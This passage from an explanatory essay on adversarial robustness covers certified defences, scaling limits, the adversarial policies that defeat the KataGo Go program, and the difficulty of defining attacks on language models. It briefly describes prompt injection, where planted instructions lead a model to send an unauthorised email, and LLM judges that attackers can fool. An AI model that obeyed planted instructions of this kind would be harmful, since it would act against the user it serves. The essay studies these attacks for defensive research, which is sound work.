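Randomised smoothing belongs partly to both views. It deals with the worst case by proof, as the separate-problem view recommends, but the proof depends entirely on accuracy under ordinary random noise. Classifying noisy images more accurately therefore directly improves the guarantee. Carlini and colleagues later did this by placing a diffusion model in front of the classifier to clean up the noisy copies, which Yuezhang and Wei describe as giving useful certified robustness. DiffPure uses the same kind of model, but here the model only has to remove random noise,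 as it was trained to do, and the proof doesn't rely on it to undo an attack. The guarantee comes from the vote over the classifier's predictions on the cleaned copies.

### Will more data and bigger models be enough?

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues found in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% accuracy under attack on the training images, but far lower accuracy under attack on new images. Ford and colleagues saw the same gap between training and test images with random noise.

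Schmidt and colleagues also proved that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. In their example, each class is a bell-shaped cluster in d dimensions. With suitable settings, a single training example is enough to classify new points accurately, but resisting ℓ∞ attacks takes a number of examples that grows roughly with √d, which is about 55 for data with as many dimensions as CIFAR-10. No algorithm can avoid this requirement, however much computing power it has. Tramèr's theorem extends the result to detectors, so letting a model decline to answer doesn't remove the need for data either.

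This suggests that the remaining errors are largely ordinary generalisation failures on a harder task. That fits the distribution-shift view's emphasis on ordinary causes, although the only distribution shift between attacked training images and attacked test images is the small one caused by overfitting. The proof applies to artificial clusters, but recent gains on ImageNet from bigger models and more data support the same conclusion.

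Model size may impose another limit. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke considered a model that fits n noisy training labels more closely than the noise justifies. If the inputs have d dimensions and the model has p parameters, its output must in places change at a rate of at least about

√(nd / p)

per unit of change in the input, ignoring constants. A model needs only about n parameters to memorise the labels, but about n × d to do so smoothly. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, n × d is about 154 million. A model with a hundredth as many parameters would have to be at least ten times as steep somewhere.

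In the law, d should reflect how many ways the images really vary. If d is instead the number of pixel values, the law implies that many image classifiers have been too small to be robust. But if photographs vary in only about 20 dimensions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimate for a single class, n × d drops to about a million, fewer parameters than most modern networks have. The law also gives only the minimum number of parameters a smooth model needs. A large network with ordinary training can have enough parameters and still be easy to fool.

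*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* provides the most direct evidence on scale. It fitted formulas relating robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to model size, training data and the quality of artificial training images. Earlier record-holders had used computing power inefficiently. A better balance between model size and data beat the previous record with 20% less computation in training and 70% less in use, and the best model reached about 74% robust accuracy. But the formulas predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off at around 90%, and that approaching that limit by scale alone would be impractical.

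The predicted limit is about the same as the estimate for people, and the reason is similar. Some permitted attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. The prediction is uncertain because it extends the formulas well beyond the models used to fit them, but progress since 2024 has been as slow as predicted. A new training method could still exceed this limit, because the formulas describe only the methods used so far.

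Nearly all of these gains come from scaling up adversarial training. Adding ordinary training data didn't make Stutz and colleagues' letter classifiers harder to fool with pixel attacks. The best evidence that scale could improve robustness without attacks in training is still the squiggles experiment with random noise, which had perfect labels, a small perturbation budget and as many new images as the researchers wanted.

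## Do language models and game-playing programs raise the same dispute?

Like the squiggles experiment, the board game Go offers perfect labels and unlimited data, but on a much larger scale. A Go program can produce as many training games as it needs by playing against itself, and the rules determine the winner. Every game has an opponent who is trying to win, so ordinary training already resembles training against an attacker. If skill and data were enough to make a model robust, the best Go programs should be robust.

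### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo, for years the strongest publicly available Go program, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, it uses the network to search through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move.

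Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position, but it couldn't see the parameters or use the gradient. It first learned to trick KataGo, when KataGo played without search, into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. A fixed rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this completely. They then repeated the training against the patched program and found a weakness that was much harder to fix.

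The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could save the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. But it usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against the unpatched program, it won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

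The attacker plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only because KataGo has a particular blind spot, which people can exploit too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot by repeating the same kind of trap, as we would expect from Goodfellow's argument about repeated mistakes.

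These games are adversarial examples only under the broad definition, because the attacker can play any legal move and has no perturbation budget. But Wang and colleagues also compared positions that differ by a single stone, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. In a pair taken from a real game, the change affected the score by at most one point and left the best moves the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This pair comes close to meeting the narrow definition. In Go, unlike with photographs, nobody can object that the attacker has changed the true label, because KataGo was winning before it made the mistakes that lost the game.

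### Were the losing positions merely rare?

All of these positions can arise in legal Go games, but they are very rare in the games KataGo plays against itself. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about attempts to defend Go programs, KataGo's developer David Wu says the network fails mainly because self-play contains too few rings for it to learn them well. He also suspects that information travels round the ring inside the network, which doesn't detect when the information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and evaluate the ring as safe.

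Adding rings to KataGo's training data stopped the original attacker but not a retrained one, which suggests that rarity was not the whole problem. From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games at 1,600 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

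Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. The table compares the win rates of an earlier attacker and a newly trained one, with the number of visits in brackets.

| Program attacked | Earlier attacker | New attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 97% (4,096) |
| KataGo retrained on rings, May 2023 | 0% (1,600) | 47% (4,096) |
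| KataGo retrained on more attacks, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | under 5% (256) | 59% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

More search makes these programs harder to beat, so in most rows the new attacker had the harder task.

The 3% in the third row comes from an attacker that had won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. Wu added positions from those games to the training data, which nearly eliminated the weakness. Tseng and colleagues then found another variant that won 75%.

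In the fourth row, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, with 18% of KataGo's training games played against the latest attacker. With modest search, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still beat the last version. A separate attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits after using about 5% as much computing power as the defended program. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence gave some protection.

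The defended program also lost 66% of its games against the KataGo network it started from. Image classifiers similarly lose clean accuracy when they are defended, but Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no fundamental conflict between playing well and playing robustly. The drop in playing strength must therefore come from the training method.

The vision transformer tested one possible cause. KataGo's networks were convolutional, so they built up information about the board from small neighbourhoods. They might have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails for large rings. A transformer can relate distant points directly, but Tseng and colleagues' transformer had the same weakness. According to KataGo's training site, the project began switching to transformers in the summer of 2026. The new networks are stronger than those in the table, but the older experiment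 gives little reason to expect the change of design alone to protect them.

### What the repeated defeats show

Rarity explains why KataGo was initially weak at rings, but not why thousands of examples failed to fix the weakness. A human novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. Wu answers that fights involving rings vary in an enormous number of ways, including the ring's size, each group's liberties and the space inside the ring. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play explores them thoroughly, and what KataGo learns from them doesn't carry over well enough to rings. Each attacker exploits only one or two of the many remaining flaws, so training against it leaves the others in place.

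This is good evidence that distribution shift causes the failures, because they occur where training data are scarce, and adding data from the right region fixes the particular failures it covers. But unlike a natural shift such as fog, this one changed whenever the defender retrained, because the next attacker found a different part of the region. For someone defending a Go program, this supports the view that adversarial examples are a separate problem.

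A defence may still be possible despite these defeats. Learning to resist a known attacker took little computing power, and in the nine-round experiment finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work if researchers could find them with less computing power. They also suspect that self-play is part of the problem, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never discover strategies that exploit its own habits. Training against a varied population of opponents might expose more of these strategies.

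The "gift" attack had a different cause. KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. Wu says similar shapes occur fairly often in normal games, where this rule almost never matters and the shape is harmless. The network's predictions in these positions hardly changed when Wu switched to a different version of the rule. KataGo seems to have learned a superficial correlation between the shape and safety, much as an image classifier might associate camels with deserts. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, but none of 200 games after Wu added examples of the attack to the training data.

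### Language models have no fixed task

Researchers can state the Go problem precisely, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the corresponding problems for large language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. The group, which includes Carlini and Tramèr, who broke many of the image defences, warns that another decade of research may bring little meaningful progress.

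An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong. With language models, researchers mostly want to know whether someone can make a model produce harmful text, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Even people often can't tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work.

Attacks on language models also usually have no perturbation budget. The budget makes sense for images because the right answer depends on the original image. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the classifier says "dog", the classifier is right. But a language model should never produce certain kinds of text, whatever the input, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to. Researchers therefore usually let the attacker write anything, and sometimes let the attacker modify the model as well. Allowing any input is too broad, because some inputs lead to harmful text without revealing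 a weakness, such as a prompt that already contains that text.

These gaps make the usual defences hard to apply. Adversarial training needs a loss, a set of allowed changes and a distribution to average over, and researchers haven't agreed on any of these for harmful text in general. Even with a substitute for the loss, the worst input is hard to find, because text consists of separate symbols that can't change gradually in the direction of a gradient. Rando and colleagues report that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst failures. Developers therefore train models mainly against known attacks, or add separate filters. Mathematical guarantees like those of randomised smoothing need a limit on the attacker's changes, which is missing here.

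Researchers often test a defence by using another language model to judge the outputs. The judge may count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, and attackers may be able to fool it too. If the defence includes a filter similar to the judge, it can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful outputs that the judge misses. Researchers must also check that the defended model is still useful, since a model can be made safe by refusing every request. Companies often update their models without announcing it, so other researchers can't repeat an experiment on the same system.

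Some problems with language models are less vague. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task for a user. The attacker's goal may be concrete, such as getting the model to send an email the user never authorised, and researchers can check whether the email was sent. But the attacker can still write anything, and a realistic test needs a working environment with email and other tools.

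### Out of which distribution?

"Out of distribution" was ambiguous for image classifiers, but researchers at least had a training set and a test set drawn in the same way. Rando and colleagues write that for language models such a test set "no longer really exists". The training data cover much of the internet, contain many near-copies of the same text, and are rarely public. Some researchers have tried to collect texts that a model had not seen, to study whether one can tell from the model which texts it was trained on. These collections often differed from the training data in other ways, which led to misleading conclusions.

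This makes Claim B very hard to test. We can't show that an attacker's request falls where there is almost no training data if we don't know what the data contain, and the internet contains a lot of strange text. Claim A is easier to defend. A company could compare attackers' requests with those of its ordinary users and would surely find differences. But that comparison uses the distribution of inputs in normal use, which is different from the distribution the model was trained on.

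Developers first train a language model on a vast general collection of text, then on much smaller, selected datasets to make it helpful and safe. An input that is ordinary compared with the general data can be very unusual compared with the safety data. "Out of distribution" therefore has no clear meaning for a language model unless we say which data we are comparing the input with.

A common explanation of why safety training fails relies on this difference. Safety training covers fewer situations than general training, so a model may be able to do something in a situation where it never learned to decline. This explanation attributes the failure to distribution shift relative to the safety data. It is plausible, and it suggests making safety training broader. But when KataGo's developer tried the same kind of remedy by adding training examples of rings, attackers found situations that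 those examples had missed. Language models may generalise better from examples than KataGo did, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Could the language problem be easier?

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their pessimism, including that preventing a behaviour everywhere may be simpler than classifying correctly. An image classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" but must never give a cat that label, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, without determining when they would be correct. Some researchers have therefore looked for internal signs that the network is about to produce a harmful answer, so that they can block such answers in every context.

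Rando and colleagues reply that dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so it's hard to define what the model must never write, let alone check that it never does. They add that detectors for adversarial images once looked promising for similar reasons, then failed against better attacks. The objection has some merit for a few narrow and extreme topics, where developers can accept a model that refuses too much. On other topics the model has to stay useful, so it must separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar, which is again a classification problem.

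Another objection is that the problems look harder only because researchers have stopped working on toy versions, as Gilmer and colleagues had urged them to. Researchers could define a bounded version for text, for instance by allowing only limited changes to a sentence, but they have mostly chosen to study realistic attackers. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating real weaknesses is valuable, even when nobody can define harm exactly. For scientific understanding, however, they recommend narrow problems with precise definitions, and argue that we have little hope of solving the vague ones if we can't solve these. The failure of defences for Go-playing programs gives their argument some support, because Go has a clear measure of success, a limited set of moves and an automatic way to find attacks.

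A third view is that developers don't need a model that never fails, because several layers of safeguards can make failures rare. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems have protected users, but object that complicated and secret safeguards are hard for outsiders to test. They also accept that newer models may well be harder to attack on average, but a determined attacker looks for the worst case, and when they wrote, most models could still produce harmful text under attack. Rare failures are tolerable if each does little damage, but not if a single one could be catastrophic.

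### Failures without an attacker

Language models also make surprising mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front are not steaming. The questions come in families of four, each with one original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

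The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. All five got at least one answer right in every family of variants, so they did not completely lack any of the abilities tested. The fall is about what we would expect from occasional, independent mistakes. If a model has a 96% to 98% chance of getting each answer right, it will get four in a row right 85% to 92% of the time.

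These failures show that a capable model can get one question right and a very similar one wrong, even when no attacker has searched for the difference. This favours the distribution-shift view, or at least the broader idea that adversarial examples belong with a model's ordinary errors. But it is hard to say whether these errors involve any distribution shift, because counting mugs is a familiar kind of task and nobody outside the companies knows how closely the questions resemble the training data.

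The exam also involved some selection, since Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen in much the same way. Ordinary progress quickly reduced errors on ImageNet-A, and the same seems to be happening on the exam. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by leading models over the previous six months. Progress may be slower on pictures, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less on pictures than on text.

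Even a perfect score would be little evidence of how well a model withstands an attacker. Every model was tested on the same variants, and nobody searched for the wording or layout that would make a particular model fail. KataGo would probably do very well on a similar test of ordinary Go positions, but it lost 97% of its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat.
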